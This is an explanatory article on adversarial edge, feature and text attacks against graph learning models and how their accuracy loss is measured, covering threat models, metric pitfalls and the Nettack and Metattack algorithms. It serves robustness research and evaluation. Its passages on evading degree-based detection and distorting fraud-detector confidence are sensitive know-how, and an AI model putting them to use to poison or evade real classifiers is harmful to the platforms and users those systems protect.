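# Attacks on graph learning models that edit edges, node features or text, and how much accuracy they remove

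## What does a graph model read, and what can an attacker change?

A graph consists of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Scientific papers and their citations form a graph, as do web pages and their hyperlinks, the members of a social network, and products that customers tend to buy together. Graph learning models use the edges and the data about each node to make predictions, most often about which of several classes a node belongs to. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the edges or node data that makes the model predict wrongly. Some people have a motive to make such changes. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites social bots with engineered biographies and connections, and fake user profiles that promote particular items in a recommendation system.

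### A citation network and one graph convolution

Nearly every experiment on these attacks uses Cora, a small citation network of 2,708 machine-learning papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven subjects: neural networks, rule learning, reinforcement learning, probabilistic methods, theory, genetic algorithms and case-based methods (Grimal, 2012, *Cora readme*). Node classification is the task of predicting a paper's subject when the data give the subjects of only some papers.

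The model reads only two tables of numbers. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with a 1 where a citation links two papers and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for every paper and a column for each of 1,433 vocabulary words, with a 1 where the paper contains the word. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on Cora with 20 labelled papers per subject, 140 in all, but their model read the words and links of every paper. They also ignored the direction of citations, so two papers are neighbours if either cites the other.

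Their model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is the plainest example of a graph neural network. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ contains one vector per node after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)}$ is just $X$. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with 1s added along the diagonal, so that every node counts as its own neighbour. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds, for each node, its number of neighbours plus one. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. For a single node $i$ the same formula reads

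$$h_i^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\;h_j^{(l)}W^{(l)}\Big),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours and $\tilde d_i$ is its entry in $\tilde D$. In words, the layer takes the node's own vector and those of its neighbours, gives less weight to nodes with many links, adds them up and transforms the sum. Kipf and Welling's classifier stacks two such layers and turns the final vector into seven probabilities, one per subject. After two layers a prediction depends on every paper up to two links away. The same holds for graph neural networks in general, as Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, explains: $k$ rounds of this aggregation bring in information from $k$ links away.

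One false link can give another paper's features more weight in the first layer's sum than the target's own. If the target paper has three neighbours, each of which also has three, every $\tilde d$ is 4, and the target's features and those of each neighbour enter the sum with weight 1/4. Suppose an attacker then links the target to an obscure paper that had only one citation link. The target's $\tilde d$ rises to 5 and the new neighbour's to 3, so the new neighbour's features enter with weight $1/\sqrt{15}$, about 0.26. The weight of each old neighbour's features drops to 0.22 and that of the target's own to 0.20. These neighbour counts are realistic for Cora, where the average paper has 3.9 neighbours according to *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks* (2024).

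### Homophily

Adding up neighbours' features helps only if neighbours have something to do with a node's class. In most of the graphs where GCNs first succeeded they do, because linked nodes tend to share a class. This tendency is homophily. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) measures it as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class:

$$h=\frac{|\{(u,v)\in E : y_u=y_v\}|}{|E|},$$

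with $E$ the set of edges and $y_u$ the class of node $u$. Cora scores 0.81 in *Diss-l-ECT* (2024), which also lists a graph named Roman Empire where only about one edge in twenty joins nodes of the same class. Graphs of that sort are heterophilous, and the classical models do worse on them.

Homophily also affects which edge edits do damage. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that an effective edge attack on a homophilous graph necessarily lowers its homophily: the attacker has to connect papers on different subjects or cut links between papers on the same subject. However, many edits that lower homophily do no damage. On heterophilous graphs, which edits do harm depends on how many links the two nodes have. If either has few, edges between different classes still do harm, but if both have many, the harmful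 edits are the ones that make the graph more homophilous. Whether a defender can find harmful edits by looking for links between unlike nodes therefore depends on the dataset.

### Three kinds of model and four kinds of input

Cora's word table omits most of what a paper's abstract contains. A text-attributed graph keeps every node's text for the model to use. Models use this text in quite different ways, so the same edit goes through different steps in each.

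A graph neural network takes numbers as input, so a text encoder first turns each node's text into a row of $X$. The encoder can be as simple as the word table, but it is now often a language model. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) writes the direct version as $x_v=f_{\text{LLM}}(t_v)$, where $t_v$ is the text of node $v$. In a longer version, a large language model first writes extra text about the node, and a second model encodes the original and extra text together. In both versions, a text edit can affect the prediction only by changing the resulting vector, so its effect depends partly on the encoder.

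GraphLLMs are large language models adapted to classify nodes from their text and their neighbours. The prompt template in *GraspLLM* (2026) has slots for a representation of the graph, a description of what the nodes stand for, the central node's text and the class names, and it ends with a question about which class the central node belongs to. Some methods add information about the neighbours to the prompt in words, so an edge determines which neighbours' text the model reads. LLaGA, as *GNN-as-Judge* (2026) describes it, instead encodes the node texts as vectors, runs a graph network over them and projects the result into the language model's vector space, so an edge edit acts much as it would on a GCN.

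Graph foundation models try to make one trained model reusable on new graphs. The first weight matrix of a GCN trained on Cora has 1,433 rows, one per word, but PubMed, another citation network, has 500 features, so the trained weights do not fit. *Toward a universal foundation model for graph-structured data* (2026) treats this mismatch as the central obstacle to such reuse. Graph foundation models therefore first convert every graph into a shared representation. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, write such a model as $g\circ\Phi$, where the map $\Phi$ takes the edges, features and text of any graph into a shared space $S$ and the decoder $g$ makes the prediction from there. Depending on the model, $S$ is the vector space of a text encoder, a set of coordinates computed from the adjacency matrix, or a codebook, which is a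 fixed list of learned vectors from which each node receives the nearest.

Models that use a text space can classify the nodes of a graph even when they have no labels for that graph. In the procedure described in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), someone writes a short sentence for each class, such as "a paper about deep learning". The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and each node receives the class whose vector is most similar to its own. The class descriptions are therefore also an input, and an unusually exposed one, because the model compares every node in the graph with the same few sentences.

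| Input | Graph neural network with a text encoder | GraphLLM | Graph foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Determine which vectors each layer adds up, and with what weight | Determine whose text enters the prompt, or shape the vectors projected into it | Feed the graph network and, in some models, the shared representation itself |
| Node features | Enter directly as rows of $X$ | Usually derived from the text, if present | Enter directly in some models; others replace them |
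| Node text | Enters through the encoder | Enters the prompt as words, or through an encoder | Enters through the encoder, in models that use text |
| Class descriptions | None: a class is one output of the last layer | Class names in the prompt | Sentences with which the model compares every node, in text-based models |

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A threat model defines several things about an attacker, including the attacker's goal. Some attackers want a single node misclassified, such as one fraudulent account, and can concentrate all their edits around it. Others want to lower accuracy over the whole graph or a large set of nodes. The term "targeted" is ambiguous because it can describe an attack on a chosen node or one that forces a chosen wrong class.

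An evasion attack changes a model's input after the model has trained on clean data, while a poisoning attack changes the data before training, so the model learns from the changes. Kipf and Welling's graph model reads all 2,708 papers during training, including those without labels, so even editing an unlabelled paper before training poisons the model.

Attacks are grouped into three levels by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's weights, which *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) calls "a strong but often unrealistic assumption". A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and so usually trains a surrogate model and designs edits against it in the hope that they transfer. This level of access is plausible for citation networks. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*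 (2026) notes that links, papers and topics are all public through services like Google Scholar, while the model may stay private. A black-box attacker typically has only the model's answers to queries, but Kumar and Mishra also use the term for attacks that rely purely on transfer from another model, so it is safer to check what access an attack assumes than to rely on the term.

Lastly, attacks differ in what the attacker may change and how much, a limit called the budget. Edge budgets are usually a percentage of the existing edges; 5% of Cora's edges is about 271. Feature budgets limit either how many entries in a node's feature vector may change or how much any entry may change. Text budgets may limit the number of altered words or altered nodes, or require the new text to stay close in meaning to the old. In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes instead of altering existing ones.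 *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) sets separate limits on new nodes, their links and their features, and studies the case of a single new node.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Put together, these choices define a search for the worst permitted edit. Lei and colleagues write it for edges and text as

$$\min_{A',\,\{s_i'\}}\ \mathrm{Acc}\big(f_\theta(\{s_i'\},A'),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

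$$\text{subject to}\quad \|A'-A\|_0\le 2\Delta_{\text{struct}},\qquad \sum_{i}\mathbf 1\{s_i'\neq s_i\}\le\Delta_{\text{text}}.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $s_i$ is the text of node $i$, and primes mark the attacked versions. $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy on the attacker's target nodes, whose true classes are $y_{\text{target}}$. The expression $\|A'-A\|_0$ counts the entries of the adjacency matrix that differ, and the factor of two accounts for each edge appearing twice in a symmetric matrix. The text constraint counts edited nodes, so rewriting an entire abstract uses as much of the budget as changing one comma. An attack on features adds an edited matrix $X'$ with its own limit.

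For evasion, $\theta$ stays fixed. Poisoning makes the problem harder, because $\theta$ is itself the outcome of training on the edited data:

$$\theta'=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(\theta;\{s_i'\},A'\big).$$

In principle, a poisoning attacker must retrain the model to test each candidate edit. Even for evasion, there are far too many possible edits to search exhaustively. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of papers, each of which could gain or lose an edge, and the number of ways to choose 271 of them has more than 1,200 digits. All practical attacks therefore approximate this search, so an attack that removes little accuracy may indicate either a robust model or a poor approximation.

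### Two meanings of "realizable"

The optimisation problem allows any edit within the budget, including edits that a person might not be able to make. The literature uses "realizable" for two different standards of whether a person could make an edit.

Kumar and Mishra call an attack realizable when the edited data are "an input the model actually accepts". By this standard, an attacker may raise every one of a Cora paper's 1,433 word entries by 0.05, because the result is still a valid row of numbers, even though no paper can contain a twentieth of a word. The stricter standard comes from computer security, where *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) distinguishes attacks on feature vectors from attacks on the objects behind them, such as programs or PDF files, and requires the second kind to produce an object that could exist. That paper uses "input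 space" for the space of real objects, while Kumar and Mishra use the term for whatever the model takes in.

It is difficult to turn a harmful feature vector back into a real object because the mapping from objects to features is neither differentiable nor invertible (*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, 2022). *CaFA* (2025), which studies ordinary database tables, finds that attacks on feature vectors often fail in practice because they break rules the data must obey.

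Some edits to edges and text are possible in the dataset but not in practice. A new citation between two papers from the 1990s can be added to the adjacency matrix, but nobody can insert a reference into an article already in print. An attacker can instead publish a new paper that cites the target, which is called node injection. Because models like Kipf and Welling's ignore the direction of citations, the target gains a neighbour without its authors' consent. An author can also reword an abstract before submitting it. Class descriptions are easy to edit in the dataset, but they normally belong to whoever runs the model, so an attacker who only supplies papers cannot edit them.

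Some experiments directly alter the model's internal vectors instead of its inputs, for instance by adding a small displacement to a node's position in the shared space $S$. Such a representation-space edit meets neither standard. An attacker who edits the inputs can only produce vectors that result from some permitted edge, feature or text, and the displaced vector may not be one of them. Kumar and Mishra therefore report these results as an upper bound on what an attack through the inputs could achieve.

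## How is the lost accuracy measured?

Measuring an attack starts with two numbers. Clean accuracy, $A_{\text{clean}}$, is the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly on unedited data. Attacked accuracy, $A_{\text{atk}}$, is the share it classifies correctly after the attacker's edits. The difference between them is the loss in percentage points, and dividing that by the clean accuracy gives the relative accuracy loss:

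$$r=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{atk}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Kumar and Mishra use this formula but call the result "attack success". *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* reports both accuracy and a "Relative Drop in Accuracy". In poisoning experiments like these, the two accuracies being compared come from different models, one trained on clean data and the other on edited data.

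For example, Lei and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with word counts as features, and it classified 85.98% of the test papers correctly. When an attack changed up to 20% of the edges, accuracy fell to 66.11%. The loss is 19.87 percentage points, or 23% of the original accuracy (19.87/85.98). The test set was a fifth of Cora, about 542 papers, so the number of correct answers fell from roughly 466 to 358. Both accuracies are averages over three random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.5 points, so variation between splits cannot explain the drop.

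The relative loss is a net figure. If the edits corrected ten of the GCN's earlier mistakes, 118 correct answers must have turned wrong to leave 108 fewer. The loss can also be negative. On a graph of Reddit users, the same kind of attack searched for edits that harm a GCN, but those edits raised the accuracy of a different model, GPRGNN, from 60.03% to 64.21%. GPRGNN is a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance.

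Relative losses are also hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of classes. Random guessing among Cora's seven subjects gives about 14% accuracy, so a GCN reduced to guessing would show a relative loss of 83%. A graph of Instagram users has only two classes, personal and business accounts, and the GCN's clean accuracy there is 63.05%, so falling to chance would be a relative loss of only 21%. Kumar and Mishra call the gap between clean accuracy and chance "headroom". An attack can also push a model below chance. On Instagram, the GCN's accuracy fell to 7.11%, so reversing its answers would have given about 93% accuracy.

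### Peak, mean and random control

Lei and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets. The budget was always 20% of the edges, with one search method for the smaller graphs and another for the larger ones. The losses of the GCN with word counts vary enormously:

| Dataset | Nodes | Classes | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Loss (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Papers | 3 | 86.84 | 80.12 | 6.7 | 8% |
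| Reddit | Users | 2 | 60.22 | 50.47 | 9.8 | 16% |
| Cora | Papers | 7 | 85.98 | 66.11 | 19.9 | 23% |
| CiteSeer | Papers | 6 | 73.93 | 54.86 | 19.1 | 26% |
| History | Books | 12 | 81.97 | 41.70 | 40.3 | 49% |
| Photo | Products | 12 | 84.23 | 38.88 | 45.4 | 54% |
| ArXiv | Papers | 40 | 71.35 | 32.86 | 38.5 | 54% |
| Computer | Products | 10 | 87.75 | 35.95 | 51.8 | 59% |
| WikiCS | Wikipedia articles | 10 | 81.92 | 20.39 | 61.5 | 75% |
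| Instagram | Users | 2 | 63.05 | 7.11 | 55.9 | 89% |

Edge edits remove up to 89% of a GCN's accuracy, but the mean loss is 45%, and a reader given only the peak would greatly overestimate the loss on PubMed. The peak also depends on which node features the GCN uses. When the GCN used features from RoBERTa, a language model, on the same edited Instagram graph, its accuracy fell only from 66.75% to 60.60%, a relative loss of 9%.

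Whether the maximum accuracy loss is a fair summary depends on what the maximum is taken over. An attacker can try several attacks and keep the best, so for a fixed dataset and budget, the maximum over attacks is the right measure of the danger. A maximum over budgets mostly reflects the largest budget tried. A maximum over datasets is the hardest to justify, because someone who wants to promote a product in a shop's network cannot do so by attacking Instagram's network instead.

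Taking the maximum also overstates the loss when measurements are noisy. Suppose ten attacks each truly cause a loss of 10%, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The largest of the ten measurements will average about 13%. Kumar and Mishra reduce this problem by averaging over random seeds, usually three, before they take the maximum.

They report both a peak and a mean accuracy loss for each foundation model, and count a model as "reached" when its peak loss from a realizable attack exceeds one half. Three of their six models pass that threshold by peak, but only two by mean. The third is ZeroG, which classifies nodes by comparing their text with class descriptions. Its peak loss is 69%, on CiteSeer, but its mean is 32% because the attack removed no accuracy on two social networks. Even the mean overstates the typical loss, because it averages the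 worst result on each dataset and so reflects an attacker who found the best attack and budget every time.

Neither figure separates the effect of the attacker's skill from the effect of the amount of change. A random control separates them by measuring the loss from random edits of the same size. In one of Kumar and Mishra's tests on the foundation model GraphAny, an attack that changed about four feature entries per node caused an accuracy loss of 52%, while the same number of random changes caused a loss of 2% to 5%, so nearly all of the attack's damage came from the choice of entries.

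Kumar and Mishra's edge attack on OpenGraph, a foundation model that computes its shared representation from the adjacency matrix, was less harmful than random edits at all three budgets on Cora and at two of three on CiteSeer. With a budget of 20% of Cora's edges, the attack caused a loss of 3.7% and random changes caused 8.6%. Two older attacks, Metattack and PGD, caused losses of 23% and 25% at the same budget on Cora, so about 15 points of their effect came from choosing which edges to change. The OpenGraph edge results do not fit Kumar and Mishra's description of their random baselines as near zero except on graphs with very dense features, since the random loss reached 10% on CiteSeer.

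### Accurate models and robust models

Many comparisons rank models by attacked accuracy alone. Since $A_{\text{atk}}=A_{\text{clean}}(1-r)$, where $r$ is the fraction of clean accuracy lost, a model can rank high because it resists the attack or because it started high. Lei and colleagues tested an edge attack on ArXiv, a large graph of computer science papers. GNNGuard, a defended graph neural network that filters out edges between dissimilar nodes, scored 71.16% both before and after the attack when it used RoBERTa features. SFT-neighbor, a GraphLLM fine-tuned to read a node's text along with its neighbours', fell from 77.84% to 77.21%. SFT-neighbor still ranks higher on attacked accuracy because it started higher. Someone choosing a model to deploy may reasonably prefer it for that accuracy, even though GNNGuard resisted the attack better.

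Ranking models by their accuracy after an attack is more misleading when the attack is weak, because the ranking then mostly repeats the clean one. For example, Lei and colleagues took a word-substitution attack designed against one text encoder and tried it on models that used word counts instead. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy fell from 85.98% to 85.30% and GNNGuard's from 82.29% to 80.38%. The GCN led by 4.9 points after the attack, but it had already led by 3.7 before it. Lei and colleagues therefore chose stronger attacks for their main comparison and excluded models with much lower clean accuracy. An attack designed around a particular model's defence might remove even more accuracy.

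Ranking models by relative loss alone has the opposite problem, because a model that gives every node the same class loses no accuracy under any attack. RobustGCN, another defended network, seems to have done something close to this in the same experiments. With vectors from the language model Mistral-7B, it scored 25.89% on the Computer dataset both before and after the attack. An ordinary GCN with the same vectors fell from 88.33% to 51.20%. RobustGCN ranks higher by relative loss (0% against 42%), but the GCN is still about twice as accurate after the attack.

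Lei and colleagues rank every model both ways and average its ranks across datasets. These averages also need care, because a model that runs out of memory on a large graph gets no rank there and its average covers fewer datasets. The defended network RUNG, for instance, has results on only six of the ten datasets.

### Test nodes the model has already seen

Kipf and Welling train their model on a graph that includes the test papers, and the model fills in the missing labels. This is called transductive learning. In inductive learning, the test nodes are added only after training. Transductive learning is a legitimate task, but it is a poor test of evasion attacks.

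Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, prove this with a deliberately trivial defence. Take any model $f$ trained on a clean graph $G$, and build a second model $\tilde f$ that keeps a copy of $G$. Whenever someone submits an edited graph $\tilde G$, the second model ignores it and classifies the stored copy:

$$\tilde f(\tilde G)=f(G).$$

No edit can change the predictions of $\tilde f$, so its attacked accuracy equals its clean accuracy and the measured loss is zero. If $f$ has the lowest possible clean error, $\tilde f$ is also an optimal solution to the robust training problem, which is to minimise the error under the worst permitted edit. But $\tilde f$ is useless in practice because it cannot classify new papers. The proof does not hold in the inductive setting, where the test nodes are new.

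Real models can come close to this trick by accident. Earlier studies had reported gains from adversarial training, in which the model trains on freshly attacked graphs, but they usually combined it with self-training. In self-training, a first model learns from the clean graph and assigns provisional labels to all unlabelled nodes, including the test nodes. A second model then trains on those labels. Gosch and colleagues measured the effects of the two methods separately for a GCN on Cora, using an attack that changed 10% of the edges. Most of the gain came from self-training, and adversarial training without it could reduce robustness.

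They then combined both ingredients in the more flexible GPRGNN and set the training attack's budget to 100% of the edges. The resulting model kept almost constant accuracy under severe attacks because it had learned to ignore the edges and predict each node's provisional label from its features. Those labels came from the clean graph, so the model had in effect memorised the answers for that graph.

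Hiding the test nodes until the attack avoids this flaw. Lei and colleagues do this in their evasion tests, so the 23% loss in the worked example is not affected. Those tests use 60% of the nodes for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They keep the transductive setting for poisoning, where the model has no clean copy to memorise.

Cora and other popular datasets were probably in the text that language models were trained on, so a model might look robust only because its training data included the right answers. To check for this, *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* includes a citation dataset released after many of the language models it tests. The advantage of language-model features over older features did not systematically depend on such leakage.

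### The victim's validation set

A validation set consists of labelled nodes that take no part in fitting the weights. Developers use it to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep. It looks like a housekeeping detail, but Lei and colleagues found that it strongly affects the measured damage of poisoning. They applied two edge attacks to Cora and CiteSeer and trained the victim with and without a validation set:

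| Dataset | Attack | Clean (%) | Attacked, no validation (%) | Attacked, with validation (%) | Relative loss without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | HeuristicAttack | 82.91 | 61.30 | 70.33 | 26% / 15% |
| Cora | Metattack | 82.91 | 75.13 | 77.86 | 9% / 6% |
| CiteSeer | HeuristicAttack | 71.65 | 65.90 | 70.64 | 8% / 1% |
| CiteSeer | Metattack | 71.65 | 62.00 | 68.82 | 13% / 4% |

Using a validation set reduced the loss in all four cases, plausibly because it lets the developer detect and discard versions of the model that fit the poisoned training data but fail elsewhere. On CiteSeer, HeuristicAttack's remaining loss is 1.0 point, about the standard deviation across the three runs, so it may be noise. Most developers use a validation set, so the losses measured with one are a better guide to practice. Two papers could run the same attack on the same graph with the same budget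 and report losses nine points apart because only one used a validation set.

### Is the original label still correct?

All of these metrics count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the node's original label. This is usually safe for images, because a person can see that the altered picture still shows a cat, but an edited graph is harder to check. If an attacker removes a paper's only two citations to work on neural networks and adds three to work on genetic algorithms, a classifier that changes its prediction may be correct given the edited citations.

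*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem on artificial graphs generated by known rules. A coin toss assigns each node to one of two classes, and the node's features are scattered around the average for that class. Two nodes of the same class are linked with probability $p$, and two nodes of different classes with probability $q$. Because the rules are known, one can calculate any node's most probable class before and after an edit.

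A few edits can be enough to change the predicted class of a node with few links. As a simplified example, suppose $p$ is four times $q$, and leave aside the features and the weak evidence from missing links. Each link to a class 1 node then multiplies the odds of class 1 by four, and each link to a class 0 node divides them by four. A node with two links, both to class 1, has odds of 16 to 1 for class 1. Adding three links to class 0 changes the odds to 16/64, or 4 to 1 against. A node with twenty links to class 1 would need twenty-one added links to reach the same odds. Most nodes in real graphs have few links, so a small budget is enough to outweigh them. A limit on the total number of edits gives these nodes little protection. In Cora-ML, a related citation network, a limit of 5% of the edges allows 798 changes, while the average node has fewer than six neighbours.

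Gosch and colleagues use the ideal classifier, $g$, as a reference for a model $f$ that agrees with it on the clean graph. An edit is truly adversarial if it changes $f$'s prediction but not $g$'s. They call $f$ over-robust if its prediction stays the same when $g$'s changes, because the edit should have changed both. For most nodes in the artificial graphs, a large fraction of the edits allowed by the usual budgets changed the most probable class. Every graph neural network they tested was over-robust, and a considerable part of the robustness measured by the usual metrics was over-robustness. They saw similar patterns on real graphs.

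Ordinary attacked accuracy can therefore mislead, because it penalises a model for correctly following changed evidence and rewards one for ignoring it. Nobody knows how much of the GCN's 19.9-point loss on Cora comes from correctly following changed evidence, because the rules that generated Cora are unknown.

Gosch and colleagues themselves reply that the same budgets also allow truly adversarial edits, so these models really are weak, even if the usual figures misstate how weak. Another reply is that a false link does not change a node's true class. A paper on neural networks is still about neural networks whatever citations someone forges, and a fraudster with respectable new contacts is still a fraudster. Even in the artificial graphs, the coin toss fixes the class before any link exists, and the edit changes only which class looks most probable. On this view, attacked accuracy is a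 sound measure of the harm an attacker can do but a poorer measure of a defect in the model, because no classifier could have recovered some of the lost answers from the edited data.

Text edits make the problem worse. Lei and colleagues' main text attack uses a language model to rewrite a node's text so that it no longer belongs to the original class, and it does this to 40% of the test nodes. SFT-neighbor's clean accuracy on WikiCS is 87.75%. If it kept that accuracy on the untouched 60% of nodes and got every rewritten node wrong, its overall accuracy would be 52.65%. Its actual accuracy under attack was 51.53%. It lost 41% of its clean accuracy, but most of that loss is what one would expect from a model that classifies nodes by their current text.

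### Harm that leaves accuracy unchanged

A classifier usually gives a probability for each class as well as an answer, and many systems act on that probability. They may block an account automatically at 95% and send it to a person at 60%. Such rules need the model to be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure of failure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

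$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes edge attacks that distort these probabilities without changing any predicted class. In its example, a fraudster adds links to both honest and fraudulent users, and the model's fraud score drops from 99% to 60%. The model still classifies the account as fraudulent, so accuracy does not change, but the score is now too low for automatic action. In the opposite attack, a fraudster already misclassified as legitimate adds links to trusted accounts, which inflates the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

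Lowering a model's confidence without changing its answer was the harder task. A method borrowed from image attacks shrinks the gap between the two most probable classes, but on a seven-class graph that gap can close with both classes at 50%, far above the minimum confidence of one seventh. Editing a single edge can also change the answer to the second class, which the attacker is trying to avoid. Dang and colleagues instead push all the class probabilities towards equality, and whenever an edit changes the predicted class, their search switches to restoring the original one. Their attack requires full access to the model, so it represents a worst case. In tests on four datasets and five calibration methods, it substantially increased calibration error while preserving accuracy.

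They find in a theoretical analysis that more accurate models, and models trained on data with more classes, are more vulnerable. If an attacker could push every confidence down to the minimum of $1/C$ for $C$ classes, the calibration error would be close to $A_{\text{clean}}-1/C$, which increases with both accuracy and the number of classes. For the GCN on Cora, this error would be about 0.72, while the relative accuracy loss would be exactly zero.

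## How are harmful edges found, and what do they cost?

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives every node a score, positive for one class and negative for the other. It classifies a node by averaging the node's score with those of its neighbours and taking the sign. If a node and its two neighbours all score +1, the average is +1. If an attacker links the node to another that scores −2, the average falls to (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25, and the prediction stays the same. A second such link lowers the average to (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2, which changes the predicted class.

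A node with nine neighbours, all at +1, takes more added links to flip. Its ten scores, including its own, add up to 10. Five added links to nodes that score −2 bring the sum to zero, and a sixth makes it negative. In general, if a node and its $d$ neighbours all score +1, the node changes class once the attacker has linked it to more than $(d+1)/m$ nodes that score $-m$. Nodes with few links are therefore easier to flip, because the six links needed for this one node could instead flip three nodes with two neighbours each.

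In this example, removing links does less damage than adding them. Removing a neighbour takes 1 off the sum, while adding a link to one of the hostile nodes takes off 2. Deletions alone can never flip the node because its own +1 remains. As Lei and colleagues note, each edge edit also affects two nodes of the original graph, so a well-chosen link between nodes of different classes can harm both nodes.

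To attack a real GCN, the attacker must find the nodes that correspond to the −2s, and the Cora graph has 3.7 million node pairs to choose from. The main attacks differ in how they avoid trying every combination.

### Nettack: one target and a linear surrogate

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann published Nettack in 2018 as an attack on a single chosen node. Its surrogate model is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers. The two weight matrices then multiply into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores become

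$$\hat A^2XW,\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

The product $XW$ gives every node one score per class from its own features, and multiplying by $\hat A$ twice averages those scores over the neighbourhood. This is the opening example with more classes, two rounds of averaging and the GCN's own weights. For a target $v$ of class $y$, the attacker looks for the edited graph that maximises

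$$\max_{c\neq y}\big[\hat A'^2XW\big]_{v,c}-\big[\hat A'^2XW\big]_{v,y},$$

which is the lead of the best wrong class over the right one. Once it is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

The search is greedy:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and keep $W$ fixed.
2. List every link that the attacker could add to the target or remove from it.
3. Discard the candidates that would visibly distort the graph's distribution of links.
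4. Compute the objective for each remaining candidate, make the best edit, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

On Cora, the greedy search scores 2,707 candidates per step, or about 13,500 for five edits, while trying every set of five would require about 1.2 quadrillion scores. Each score also takes little compute, because an edit to the target's links changes only one relevant row of $\hat A^2$, and the attacker can update that row from the nodes within two links. However, the greedy search can miss a pair of edits that work only together. Nettack can also edit the links of nearby nodes when the attacker does not control the target, but that adds many more candidates.

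The check in step 3 relies on a regularity of many real networks: the number of nodes with $d$ links falls off roughly as $d^{-\alpha}$. Nettack estimates the exponent from the $n$ nodes that have at least $d_{\min}$ links,

$$\alpha\approx 1+n\Big[\sum_i\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\Big]^{-1},$$

and does the same for the edited graph and for both graphs pooled. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of a set of link counts under its best-fitting exponent, the test statistic is

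$$\Lambda=2\big[\ell(D)+\ell(D')-\ell(D\cup D')\big],$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the link counts before and after the edits. Nettack allows an edit only while $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004. Two samples from one and the same power law would differ by more than that 95% of the time, so the rule is strict. It protects the attacker only from a defender who examines link counts. A defender who compares the texts at the two ends of each link would still see a neural-networks paper tied to one on genetic algorithms.

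Nettack evaluates its edits on a surrogate model with fixed weights, but experimenters often use it for poisoning, where they train the victim model on the edited graph. In that setting, the attack works only to the extent that the retrained model resembles the surrogate.

### Metattack: gradients through training

An edge added before training has two effects. It changes which vectors the model adds up for a node, and it changes the weights that the model learns. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, takes both into account. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation that starts from the adjacency matrix. If the surrogate trains for $T$ steps with step size $\eta$,

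$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t;A'),$$

then every $\theta_t$ after the first depends on $A'$, and the chain rule gives the effect of an edge on the attacker's loss:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{dA'}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A'}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA'}.$$

The first term is the direct effect on the neighbourhood sums, and the second is the effect through the weights. For each pair of nodes, the attacker computes a score by multiplying this gradient by $1-2A'_{uv}$, which is +1 for a missing link and −1 for an existing one. A high score therefore always means that the flip is harmful. The attacker flips the pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate and repeats the process.

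The attacker wants errors on nodes whose labels are unknown, so $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ cannot be computed directly on those nodes. One version of Metattack measures the loss on the labelled training nodes instead. Another uses a model's predictions in place of the missing labels. Lei and colleagues tried both versions and a mixture, and chose the predicted labels because that version did the most damage.

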